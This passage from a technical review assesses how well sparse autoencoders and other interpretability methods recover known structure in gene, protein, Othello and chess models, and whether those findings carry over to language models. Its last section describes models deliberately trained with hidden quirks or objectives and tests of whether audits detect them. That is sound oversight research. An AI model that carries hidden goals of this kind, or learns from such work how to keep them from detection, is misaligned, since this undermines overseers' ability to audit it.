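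Kendiukhov also reports that 99.8% of the features are invisible to a standard method that finds the main directions of variation, but the comparison used only the top 50 directions in each layer. The features are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each direction could closely match only about two of them. At most around 100 of the 4,608 features could have matched, so about 98% would have been "invisible" whatever the SAE had found.

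The annotation rate is also a much weaker result than an F1 score. A feature counts as annotated if it overlaps significantly with any one of thousands of gene groups, even if it misses most of the genes in that group. Annotated Geneformer features had nearly eight annotations each on average, so many of the labels don't identify a single concept.

Gene expression is a confounder here. Genes in the same pathway are often active in the same cells, so any method that groups genes by their activity will find some pathways. The choice of comparison genes also matters. Kendiukhov trained the Geneformer SAEs on one line of leukemia cells. If the comparison includes genes that are inactive in those cells, even a random set of active genes may appear to share basic functions such as growth and division.

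A useful baseline would group genes directly by how their activity rises and falls together, without Geneformer, and annotate the groups in the same way. If those groups had a similar annotation rate, the 52.4% would show that the SAE had recovered real biology, but not that Geneformer had added anything to the measurements.

### The gene-silencing test

Kendiukhov then used a different kind of evidence, from an earlier laboratory experiment in which other researchers had reduced the activity of individual genes in the leukemia cells with a technique called CRISPRi and measured how other genes responded. Such experiments can help distinguish regulation from co-expression. Two genes may be active together only because something else controls both, but if a transcription factor controls a gene, reducing the factor's activity should change that gene's activity.

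Kendiukhov ran cells with a silenced gene and normal cells through Geneformer and compared their SAE features at one layer. The test covered 100 genes, including 48 transcription factors with known targets in the TRRUST database. At least one feature changed significantly for 92 of the 100 genes. But the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%), below Kendiukhov's 30% standard for success.

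To test whether a limitation of the SAE explained the result, Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of leukemia cells and healthy cells from several tissues. At the same layer, the number of successful transcription factors rose from three to five, but the five included none of the original three. This suggests that some or all of the successes were due to chance.

Kendiukhov concludes that the bottleneck is Geneformer itself, which represents which genes are active together but very little about which genes control which. This is plausible because Geneformer learned to predict genes from other genes in the same cell, and knowing which genes are active together is often enough for that. In Schuster's simulation of gene activity, features also matched the measurements much better than they matched the hidden processes that produced those measurements.

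But the control changed only the SAE's training data, so a larger dictionary or a different design might have given another result. The test may also miss real effects. On average, only 2.5 features changed for each silenced gene, and Kendiukhov represented each feature by 20 genes, so the test compared a factor's known targets with about 50 genes. TRRUST lists only a fraction of real targets, and the test had only 20 cells for each silenced gene.

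The test can also mislead because the silenced cells' gene activity is part of Geneformer's input. Features for a factor's targets could change just because the targets became less active, even if Geneformer has learned nothing about regulation. If the targets barely change, the features may not respond even if Geneformer has learned exactly which genes the factor controls. Applying the same test directly to the measured gene activity would show how many of the 48 factors could have succeeded, which would put a ceiling on the SAE's score. A supervised probe on Geneformer's original activations, tested on factors left out of the probe's training, would then help show whether the failures came from the SAE or Geneformer.

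### Attention and co-expression

A companion study supports Kendiukhov's explanation without using SAEs. Geneformer and scGPT use attention to pass information between genes, and some researchers have taken strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested whether attention could predict which genes would change when another gene was silenced.

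The table shows AUROC scores for two types of human cell.

| Predictor | Leukemia cells | Retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes in Geneformer | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the activity of the two genes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| How much the second gene's activity varies | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Variability, average activity and how often the gene goes undetected | 0.90 | 0.94 |

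The last two predictors ignore which gene was silenced. They work because some genes are more likely than others to change measurably after almost any disturbance. Adding attention to the combined predictor changed its score by less than 0.001 in both cell types.

Without this baseline, the retinal cell results could be mistaken for evidence that Geneformer had learned regulation. Attention clearly beat correlation in those cells, but its score fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing, when Kendiukhov compared genes with similar activity levels and variability. Garg found a similar problem with scGPT, where the amount of sequencing per cell explained much of a probe's score.

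The study makes it more likely that the models, and not just the SAEs, lack regulatory information. It doesn't settle the question, because attention is only one part of a model and the information could be elsewhere in the activations. The two studies also share some data and the TRRUST database, so they could share errors. Kendiukhov acknowledges that there was no decisive positive control, a case in which the analysis recovers known regulation. Without one, a negative result could be due to the test rather than the models.

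### The case for biology as a proving ground

Kendiukhov argues that biological models may be the best real-world place to test interpretability methods. Researchers can compare these models with decades of experiments, pathway databases and large gene-silencing studies. With a language model, they often have no outside fact that shows whether an apparent concept or computation is correct. Kendiukhov also warns against studying only features that match existing labels. In a later analysis of one Geneformer layer, 8 of the 20 features with the most connections to other features had no annotation.

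The gene-silencing test supports part of this argument. The atlas looked like a broad success when judged by pathway labels alone, but the gene-silencing test provided a different kind of biological evidence that raised serious doubt about that success. Few language-model studies can compare their results against a second kind of evidence in this way.

The experiments provide ground truth about cells, but a model can predict gene activity well without learning how cells work. This makes failures much harder to interpret than in Othello. Probes and edits have already shown that OthelloGPT represents and uses information about who owns each disc, so an SAE that doesn't find this information has missed something the model uses. If an SAE misses a transcription factor's targets in Geneformer, the cause could be the SAE, the model, the database or the experiment.

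## Testing whether recovered features drive the model

A feature can match a known variable perfectly and have no effect on the model's output. Suppose a chess model stores "a knight stands on f3" along two directions, and its later layers use only the first. Both directions carry the same information, so a feature for either one has an F1 score of 1. Only removing the first changes the model's moves, but no score based on activations can distinguish the two.

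*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. Ordinary inputs show how the output responds to the kinds of variation they contain, but not to other kinds. Two networks could therefore agree on all those inputs and still respond differently to the same edit.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, the language model Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by a standard method barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. They picked this example after seeing the results, but the wider pattern is similar. Across four combinations of model and SAE, predictions from the model's gradient (its sensitivity to small changes in the activations) got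 the direction of the effect right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from linear probes. A probe that reads only the last position predicts no change when a feature fires elsewhere, which may be why its score can fall below 50%.

Balogh and Jelasity found signs of the same problem in their chess models. At the last layer, the changes that would most affect the board probe were almost perpendicular to those that would most affect the predicted move. When they chose moves to confuse the probe, the models trained on the largest datasets made some illegal replies, and at least four in five of these were also illegal on the board the probe read. The models therefore contained the information needed to reject those replies but did not use it.

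### Two causal questions and a procedure

In biology, asking whether a feature matters can mean asking whether it drives the network or whether the relation it suggests holds in the real cell or protein. Editing the network can answer only the first question, and the second requires laboratory data. For example, a Geneformer feature for one gene might raise the model's prediction for another gene, even if silencing the first gene in a cell leaves the second unchanged.

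A typical test of the first question has five steps:

1. Choose a feature using one set of inputs, and keep other inputs for the test.
2. Predict which outputs should change and which should stay the same.
3. Remove or amplify the feature and run the rest of the network.
4. Repeat the edit with random vectors of the same length, and with other features that fire about as often and as strongly.
5. Check for side effects on outputs that should not have changed.

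If a feature has strength z and direction d, removing it changes the activation x to x − zd. Amplifying it gives x + αd, where the researcher chooses α. Both formulas preserve the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Some researchers instead replace x with the SAE's edited reconstruction. They then need to compare the model's output with its output under the unedited reconstruction, because reconstruction errors alone can change the output.

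*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives a good example of the fourth step. On one language-model task, removing nine selected features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar frequency and strength left an average accuracy of 93.6%, so the drop depended on the particular features removed, not just the number.

### An Othello example

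In a game, the rules determine exactly what should happen after an edit. Suppose black opens at d3 in Othello, which flips the white disc on d4. Black now has discs on d3, d4, d5 and e4, white has one on e5, and it is white's turn. A researcher then edits the model's activations to change d4 from "yours" to "mine", which makes it white again.

| Board | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| Original | c3, c5, e3 |
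| With a white disc on d4 | c5, d2, d6, e3, f4 |

The move to c3 becomes illegal because it relied on trapping the disc on d4, which is now white. The moves to d2, d6 and f4 become legal because they now trap the discs on d3, d5 and e4 respectively. The model would make four errors if the edit had no effect, by including c3 and missing the three new moves. The moves to c5 and e3 should remain, so they are a check for side effects. The model can't have memorized the answer, because black's first move always flips a disc and so no real game can reach the edited board.

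The original OthelloGPT edits passed tests like this, including on boards that legal play cannot reach. Lee and colleagues also compute the correct moves from the rules, and note that researchers can change several squares at once by adding the edits together.

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin flipped two discs in the model's representation of the board by editing a single layer. The model stopped predicting the moves that had become illegal and gave the new legal moves about the same probability as the other legal moves. Another edit flipped the disc in the corner a1, which should not have changed the legal moves. But the edit also flipped b2 in the model's representation, and the model then gave the legal move b4 a low probability. The probe directions for a1 and b2 overlapped, which could mean that the model itself mixes the two squares or that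 the probe had learned to use b2 as a clue to a1.

Baldwin also replaced the entire activation with one calculated from a different board. In about 28,000 tests, this worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the board was most readable at layer 6. The best layer for reading a variable is therefore not always the best for changing it, which is another reason for caution about negative results from the last layer, such as those of Balogh and Jelasity.

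### Probe and SAE edits in a chess model

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, ran a much larger test on a 12-layer chess model they trained on 94 million online games. In each test, they found the piece the model was most likely to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square. They then measured how much probability the model assigned to moves that would be legal without the piece.

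| Edit | Board used for scoring | Probability on legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.997 |
| None | Piece removed | 0.410 |
| Probe direction | Piece removed | 0.888 |
| SAE-based directions | Piece removed | about 0.41 |
| Activation from six tokens later | Later position | 0.620 |

The results for probes and later activations come from 498,058 edits, and those for SAEs from another 403,848. As a control, Davis and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as the probe edits. The model's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time with the random vectors, compared with 0.05% with the probe edits, so the size of the probe edits can't explain their effect.

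However, the test doesn't fully establish that the edit removed the piece from the model's representation of the board. An edit could also score well just by suppressing the model's most likely move, since most of its other likely moves would still be legal. Karvonen's chess edits have the same weakness, because they also removed the piece the model was about to move.

One example is more convincing. After 1.e4 d5, the model gave a 75.8% probability to capturing the pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues edited only black's pawns, returning the one on d5 to d7 and moving another from e7 to e5, which left white's pawn on e4 with no legal move. The model then gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the pawn from d2. Suppressing the edited piece can't explain this result, because the edit didn't directly change the white pawn.

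Davis and colleagues report that probe edits succeeded 88% of the time and SAE edits 41%. The success rate with no edit was also 41%, and the SAE edits improved on it by a statistically significant but negligible amount.

An SAE feature could still control the board, because the researchers didn't edit individual features that matched a piece. They used directions built from many features, either by training a probe on the feature strengths or by comparing average strengths with and without the piece. The SAEs had also lost much of the information about the board. At the best layer, a probe on their features classified 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% for a probe on the original activations and 78% for one given only the embeddings the model starts from. On average, only about 14 features were active at once, while a chess position can have up to 32 pieces, so a less sparse SAE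 might have done better.

### Steering antibody and protein models

The clearest case of a feature that matches a known property but doesn't control the model's output comes from antibodies. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) studied p-IgGen, a small model that generates antibody sequences one amino acid at a time. Cells assemble antibody genes from segments, and the researchers tried to make the model use one common segment, IGHJ4, more often.

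They first trained TopK SAEs. In the last layer, the feature that best matched IGHJ4 had an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.51 for a feature that always fires. In earlier layers, the best features scored 0.93 to 0.95. They amplified each of the three best features from the last layer and generated 1,000 sequences at each strength. None reliably increased the share of sequences with IGHJ4. They report that features from other layers and for other segments also failed, but give no figures.

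The positions where these features fire may explain the failure. Two of the three fire on amino acids found in every human version of this segment, and distinguish IGHJ4 by the sequence just before those amino acids. By then, the model has already generated much of the segment. The features may reflect which segment the model generates without influencing which one it is.

Haque and colleagues then trained Ordered SAEs, which are related to Matryoshka SAEs. An Ordered SAE arranges its features in a fixed sequence and must reconstruct the activation from the first feature alone, then from the first two, and so on. This encourages the early features to represent broad properties. Amplifying feature 12 steadily increased the share of IGHJ4 (a correlation of 0.94 between edit strength and share), and amplifying feature 49 steadily reduced it (−0.98). The researchers had expected these opposite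 effects from the features' correlations with IGHJ4, so a general disturbance of the model is unlikely to explain them.

The TopK features fire at one or two recognizable positions, while the Ordered features fire at positions scattered across the sequence. A researcher who looked only at where features fire would probably find the TopK features easier to interpret, even though they were useless for control.

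Strongly amplifying feature 12 had small side effects. The generated heavy chains differed from the closest natural sequences at 23.8 positions on average, compared with 22.9 for natural sequences. A separate protein model scored the two groups as about equally plausible, and a standard program recognized all 1,000 generated chains as antibodies.

But the study doesn't establish that the ordering caused the difference. The TopK SAEs had dictionaries four times as large as those of the Ordered SAEs and trained on 1.8 million sequences rather than 100,000. Haque and colleagues also steered two other antibody models successfully with Ordered features, but did not report trying TopK features in those models. Correlations near 1 show that the effect was steady but don't measure its size.

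Simon and Zou had more success with ordinary SAE features in ESM-2, although on a much simpler task. Collagen, the main protein in connective tissue, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features fire on this pattern. Simon and Zou gave the model a short sequence with a glycine and hid the amino acid three positions later. When they amplified one of these features only at the visible glycine, the model became more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position. In longer sequences, the effect continued over several repeats and gradually weakened.

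For comparison, Simon and Zou amplified the three features that best detected glycine in general, with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.99 and 0.86. Amplifying these features changed the prediction only at the edited position. The control is useful because both sets of features fire on glycine, but only one carries information about the repeating pattern. The evidence is still limited to one pattern that is easy to check. Simon and Zou note that steering more complex properties is harder, partly because it is difficult to tell whether an edit worked.

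### Binding features in genome models

In a study of Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2, Ali matched features to binding motifs and ruled out matches caused by GC content and repeats. Ali then removed individual features while the models ran and measured the change in the models' predictions. The test covered three transcription factors (CTCF, GATA1 and REST). For each combination of factor and model, 7 to 14 of the 15 features tested had a causal effect related to binding. Scrambling the binding labels or removing randomly chosen features produced no detectable signal.

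The scrambled labels are a strong control because they keep the same sequences and edits but break the link with binding. The random features are a weaker control unless they fire about as strongly as the tested ones, since removing a feature that barely fires will do little. Ali's conclusion that the models use these features to represent binding in particular cell types, and not just the presence of a motif, needs qualifying because the models receive only DNA, which is nearly the same in every cell type. They can represent sequence patterns that tend to accompany binding in one cell type, but they have no information about which cell type the DNA came from.

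*Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* shows why researchers should report the size of an effect as well as its ratio to a control. Steering toward a different cellular context closed 11.2% of the gap in the model's predictions, 4.5 times as much as random steering. The features clearly influenced the predictions, but steering left almost 90% of the gap open.

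### Tracing circuits in single-cell models

Some experiments measure how removing a feature changes other features instead of the output. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed 120 well-annotated features from Geneformer one at a time, using 200 leukemia cells. After each removal, he measured the change in every SAE feature in the later layers. He counted a link if the change was consistent across cells and averaged more than half a standard deviation. He found 52,116 links, with an average effect of 1.05 standard deviations.

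Removing the first feature weakened the second in 80.1% of these links. Kendiukhov calls links of this kind inhibitory, even though the first feature normally strengthens the second. Many of the links make biological sense. For example, removing a feature for DNA repair weakened a later one for the response to DNA damage.

In 52.9% of links between annotated features, the two features shared at least one biological label. This result is less convincing than it seems, because features often have many labels and some linked pairs share more than 100. It would need to be compared with the rate for random pairs. The figure also depends on the SAE, rising to 68.8% when Kendiukhov used SAEs trained on several tissues with the same model and cells.

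The second check compared the causal links with a separate map of which features tend to be active together. The overlap was almost exactly what we would expect by chance, because the map included 91% to 95% of the features affected by removals and 89% to 95% of all 4,608 features in the same layers.

Kendiukhov then tested whether the links hold in real cells by converting them into predictions about pairs of genes and comparing these with gene-silencing experiments. Across 282,250 pairs, the predicted direction was right 56.4% of the time, and the correlation between predicted and measured effect sizes was only 0.04. For 36 of the 599 silenced genes (6%), significantly more of the predicted targets responded than expected, but about 5% of genes would pass this test by chance.

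The 56.4% agreement may be no better than chance. If 80% of the predictions and 60% of the measured changes were negative, the two would agree 56% of the time even if they were unrelated. In the earlier test, changed features matched the known targets of only 3 of 48 transcription factors. Together, these results suggest that the links describe Geneformer's computation much better than they describe gene regulation.

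Kendiukhov found a similar problem in a separate study of attention. He ranked Geneformer's attention heads, the units that pass information between genes, by how well they matched known gene regulation. Removing the top 50 caused no significant loss in performance, while removing random heads did.

### How interventions mislead

An edit can push activations outside their normal range. In the chess model of Davis and colleagues, weak edits had little effect, while very strong ones made the model output nonsense. The right strength can vary between inputs. Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* that edits should get weaker as the game gets longer to keep the output valid. Testing a range of strengths helps, but even an edit of normal size can create an unnatural combination, such as a square that is both empty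 and occupied. Removing a feature that is almost always active is also unnatural, and setting it to its average strength is often a milder test.

Another danger is that almost any large disturbance might produce the measured effect. Random vectors of equal length are a useful but weak control. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with any particular direction, so it may barely affect anything the model uses. Real features with similar frequency and strength are a stronger control. In the chess experiment, adding the activation from six tokens later was also a strong control, because that vector contained real information about the game. It disrupted the model much more than a random vector did, but did not reliably produce the later board.

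A combined score can also hide a failed edit, as in Korznikov and colleagues' causal editing test, so researchers should report the intended change separately from the side effects.

A feature can also matter even if removing it has little effect, because the model may have a backup. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) removed features tied to single words or word fragments in language models and checked whether the matching prediction kept roughly its original rank. It often did for one family of SAEs, which suggests that other features carried the same information. So a single feature can seem necessary or unnecessary depending on how the SAE divides up the activations.

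Later layers can also undo an edit. Baldwin trained an Othello model on games in which each player favored one corner. A probe identified the favored corner with 99% accuracy, but editing along its directions never fully reversed the model's preference. The edit disturbed the model's representation of the board, and later layers then restored that representation, probably because attention still had access to the original moves. Stronger edits made the model give legal and illegal moves similar probabilities. Much of the probe's accuracy may have come from the board itself, since a probe on a model that had never seen players with a favored corner reached 93%.

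Removing several related features together, or repeating an edit at several layers, can reveal a role that a single edit misses. But these larger edits are more likely to disrupt the model in unrelated ways, so the control edits need to cover the same number of features and layers.

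## What the results can say about language models

An SAE design might recover most of the Othello board, or miss two-thirds of the protein concepts on a list. To learn anything about language models from either result, a researcher has to argue that whatever caused it is also present in those models.

The recovery rates don't transfer to language models. Coverage of 52% in Othello depends on the rules of the game, the list of variables and the scoring code, so there is no reason to expect the same number for English text. Simpler conclusions are more likely to hold, such as that an SAE can miss a variable the model uses, or that one design isolates concepts better than another.

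### The case for transfer

The game models have a lot in common with language models. OthelloGPT and the chess models are transformers that learned to predict the next token, and the chess models read games as ordinary text. Researchers also use the same SAE designs in both settings. They introduced p-annealing on chess and Othello models, and it is one of the seven designs in the language-model benchmark SAEBench.

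An SAE receives only lists of numbers, and nothing in its loss refers to words, chess pieces or amino acids. If a wrong answer lowers the loss for activations with a certain structure, the same mistake should lower it for a language model whose activations have that structure.

There is some evidence that this happens. When one concept implies another, sparsity encourages an SAE to leave gaps in the feature for the more general concept, as in the "mammal, except pigs" example. This is called feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues describe how, in a language model, a feature for words that start with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, because other features fire on those words instead.

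*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) describes two more faults in SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2 Small. The SAEs tended to learn features with large strengths, and they split what seemed to be a single concept into many features. The paper also reproduces both faults in toy models. Finding the same fault in both settings is better evidence that toy-model results transfer to language models than a shared architecture is, because it shows that at least this result carries over.

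### The case against transfer

A game has a fixed set of variables. An SAE with 4,096 features has about five for each of the 768 piece positions in chess, so it has room for all of them. A language model may represent far more concepts than any SAE has features, so the SAE would have to leave most of them out. Chess is therefore only a mild test of which concepts an SAE leaves out when it has too few features.

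The data are also much narrower than the text language models are trained on. An SAE for a chess model can use its whole dictionary on chess, while one for a language model has to cover legal documents, code, Arabic and everything else in that text. The models are much smaller too, and a larger model may represent concepts that a smaller one lacks.

Many concepts in language have no sharp boundaries. A passage can be slightly sarcastic, and it may not be clear at which word the sarcasm begins. In chess, a knight is either on f3 or not after every move, so each position has the yes-or-no label that an F1 score needs. A method's success on chess models is therefore little evidence about how well it handles concepts like sarcasm.

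Researchers who test SAEs on language models have raised similar objections. Makelov and colleagues worry that concepts meaningful to people, including board-game concepts, may not match the model's computations. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) write that board-game tests are domain-specific and may not generalize to realistic models. Edits to OthelloGPT's board representation largely answer the first objection for that model, but not the second.

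### Why a failure is usually more informative

If a game is easier than language in every relevant respect, a method that works on language should nearly always work on the game. A method that fails on language might also work on the game. Failure on the game is therefore strong evidence that a method won't work on language, but success is only weak evidence that it will.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose we initially give a method a 0.5 chance of working on language models. If it does, it has a 0.9 chance of passing the game test. If it doesn't, it still has a 0.5 chance of passing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method works on language is

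after a pass: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

after a failure: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17

The pass raises our confidence by only 0.14, while the failure lowers it by 0.33. Passing three such tests would raise our confidence to 0.85 if the tests were independent. But tests on Othello, chess and synthetic data share many assumptions, so a method that passes one for the wrong reasons may pass the others for the same reasons.

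A stricter test makes a pass more convincing. If a method that doesn't work on language had only a 0.1 chance of passing, a pass would raise the probability that the method being tested works on language to 0.90. This is why controls such as random weights are important. A score that even SAEs with frozen random parts can reach, as some did on Gemma, barely changes that probability.

The asymmetry can reverse when the test is harder than language. Suppose a method that works on language has a 0.4 chance of passing, and one that doesn't has a 0.1 chance. A pass then raises the probability that the method works on language from 0.5 to 0.8, while a failure lowers it only to 0.4.

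Othello may be harder than language because OthelloGPT has more active features per dimension, but the difference may not be large, so density alone is a weak reason to dismiss failures in Othello. A board has 64 true square states, or one for every eight of OthelloGPT's 512 dimensions. The earlier estimate of roughly 200 active features for Gemma-2-2B gives about one for every 12 dimensions. Both figures are rough, since OthelloGPT also represents facts other than square states and an SAE's active features aren't a count of the model's concepts.

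Synthetic data can also be too hard, for instance if the concepts overlap more than they would in a real network. Researchers also disagree on the more basic question of whether superposition is common in real networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for it. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an early image model were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this mostly to problems with the architecture and weak interpretability tools, and reports that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret after ordinary architectural improvements.

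Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the last-layer result is for image models. If it also holds for language models, most synthetic tests pose a problem that language models rarely have. SAEs' failures on these tests would then be weaker evidence that they get language models wrong, but researchers would also need SAEs less, because they could study the neurons directly.

### Supervised dictionaries for one task

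Researchers can also test methods on a small part of a language model where they already know much of the answer. Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Researchers had already worked out roughly how the model does this. Some attention heads detect the repeated name and its position, and later heads use this information to copy the other name.

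Makelov and colleagues describe each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. They then build a dictionary with labels, using one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "the next name is Mary" is

u(Mary) = (average activation when the next name is Mary) − (average activation over all sentences)

For example, suppose the average activation is (1, 1) over all sentences, (3, 1) when the next name is Mary and (1, 2) when it is John. The vectors are then (2, 0) for Mary and (0, 1) for John. To change Mary to John, a researcher subtracts the Mary vector and adds the John vector, which turns an activation of (3.2, 0.9) into (1.2, 1.9). If an attribute isn't linearly readable from the activations, its vectors shrink toward zero as the amount of data grows, so their length is a rough check on whether the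 model represents the attribute.

The researchers apply the same three kinds of test to this dictionary and to SAEs:

- **Reconstruction:** They replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measure how well the model still does the task. They also do the reverse, keeping only the average activation and whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, the model should then do about as badly as with the average alone.
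- **Control:** They edit one attribute and check whether the model behaves as if that attribute had changed.
- **Interpretation:** They match features to attributes with F1 scores and check whether editing the matching features has the expected effect.

Performance on the task is the log-probability of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. It averages about 3.3, and a difference of that size means the correct name is about 27 times as likely as the repeated one. A reconstruction that reduced the difference to 3.0 would keep 91% of the original performance.

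The reconstruction and control tests don't require an SAE to have the same features as the labeled dictionary. This avoids a problem with the coverage measure in Othello, where an SAE could describe the board accurately with features for groups of squares and still score low. The labeled dictionary also gives a realistic standard for what an SAE could achieve.

Makelov and colleagues report that Gated and TopK SAEs were competitive with the labeled dictionary in separating and controlling the attributes. But the SAEs that could edit attributes about this well were trained only on sentences for this task, which removes much of what makes language harder than a board game. SAEs trained on general text also had interpretable features for the task, but that is a weaker result than being able to edit the attributes.

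The list of attributes is still a hypothesis about the model. Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of attributes strongly affected how well the dictionary approximated the activations, and the alternatives they tried did no better than the three attributes from earlier research. But unlike a list of chess pieces, the list of attributes can be tested directly, because a dictionary built from the wrong ones should fail to preserve the model's performance.

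This approach takes a lot of work, since few tasks have been studied in this much detail. Venhoff and colleagues automate part of it. They take pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and estimate which connections inside the model carry the difference. Testing each connection separately would be slow, so they approximate its effect as

effect ≈ (activation on the second prompt − activation on the first) × gradient

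where the gradient is averaged over the two prompts. They then build labeled dictionaries at the most important locations. They also let the strength of each vector vary, because most attributes don't behave like simple on-off switches.

The researchers also found a way to use fewer SAEs. Each attention head in a transformer adds its output to a running total that passes from layer to layer, so an SAE that reconstructs the total should represent any important direction that a head adds. Researchers can therefore test a few SAEs trained on the running total instead of training one for every head. The method was applied to Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B.

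The method finds where a model processes an attribute, but researchers have to choose the task and list the attributes. It also relies on an approximation, which can miss a location where the output responds strongly to a large change but not to a small one. The labeled dictionaries are therefore an estimate of the ground truth, and a mismatch with an SAE could come from an error in the dictionary.

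### Whether rankings agree

Tests with known answers would still be useful if they ranked SAE designs in the same order as tests on language models, even if recovery rates don't carry over. SAEBench allows a partial comparison of the two rankings. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M for it and compared them on eight measures.

Several of these measures test whether the SAE separates concepts. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, so it learns to use gender as a clue to profession. They then remove the few SAE features most closely related to gender and measure again how accurately the classifier recognizes profession. Accuracy should rise if the SAE has isolated gender in those features.

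| Question | Games and synthetic data | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Do p-annealing and Gated SAEs beat ordinary ReLU SAEs? | Yes, on coverage in games | Yes, on absorption and three measures of separation |
| Are larger dictionaries better? | Yes, on coverage and board reconstruction | Better descriptions and reconstruction, but usually more absorption |
| Do Matryoshka SAEs isolate concepts best? | First in one synthetic study, last in another | Best on five of eight measures on Gemma-2-2B |
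| Do TopK SAEs beat ReLU SAEs? | No, in one synthetic study | Yes, on absorption and three measures of separation |

The game and language model results agree most clearly on p-annealing and Gated SAEs, which beat ordinary SAEs in both settings. On language models, p-annealing consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs, while Gated SAEs did better on loss recovered. Choosing either design over the ordinary one based on the game results would have been reasonable for language models.

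The results for dictionary size are more worrying. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features on language models, absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. For most designs, ablating a fixed number of features also became less effective at removing a spurious correlation. These results don't directly contradict the game results, because the sizes and measures differ. But coverage is based on the single best match, so an SAE's score doesn't fall if it also creates many narrower features.

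The ranking of Matryoshka SAEs on language models also depends on sparsity. They did best with roughly 40 to 200 active features, but often lost their advantage above 200. If the right number for Gemma is roughly 200, as estimated earlier, much of the advantage appears when the SAEs have too few active features. Matryoshka SAEs may therefore be better only when that number is set too low.

Some rankings don't even carry over from one language model to another. Matryoshka SAEs were clearly better at removing spurious correlations on Gemma-2-2B, but this advantage disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions and demographics less well. If so, the test on Pythia can't rank the SAEs properly, for the same reason that a protein test can't when it uses concepts the model never learned.

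Tests with known answers are better for checking a specific prediction than for choosing the best design overall. If a new design is supposed to reduce absorption, synthetic data with nested concepts can show whether it does. Researchers can then repeat the test on a language model, using concepts that a probe can read.

### Models with planted behaviors

Researchers can also train a language model to behave in an unusual way, so that the right answer is known, and test whether a method can identify the behavior. They call such a model a model organism. In one experiment, teams used SAEs and other techniques to find a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. Such successes suggest the methods could also find problems that arise by accident, but a planted behavior may be easier to find than a natural one.

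Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They trained small language models of about a billion parameters to have one of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when discussing the military.

They used seven training methods. Three added the quirk after the model's normal training, using example conversations, documents that mention the quirk indirectly, or pairs of better and worse answers. Another three were the same, but with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The last, which was meant to be more realistic, repeated one stage of the model's original training with the quirk worked into part of the data.

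A stronger quirk would be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under all seven methods. They also checked that the quirks rarely appeared in unrelated conversations, and excluded some models whose ordinary outputs revealed the quirk.

They then tested four interpretability methods. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Another steered the model with the average difference between its activations and those of the original model. The other two translated activations into words the model might say next. They also tried SAEs but found "little valid signal" and left them out of the main results.

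The results varied widely between training methods, even though the quirks were equally strong. The realistic training method usually gave one of the lowest scores for activation oracles and steering. The researchers also trained models from a different family to imitate the quirky models' outputs, and these copies were even harder to interpret.

| Models | Activation oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Models trained directly, average | 41.1% |
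| Models trained with the realistic method | 10.8% |
| Copies of other models, average | 16.3% |
| Copies of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Copies of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Copies of models trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual methods may make quirks easy to find partly because the training data have an unnatural style. The copies learn only from another model's ordinary outputs, so they wouldn't pick up that style. This explanation fits the results but needs a direct test, because the copies also differ from the originals in other ways.

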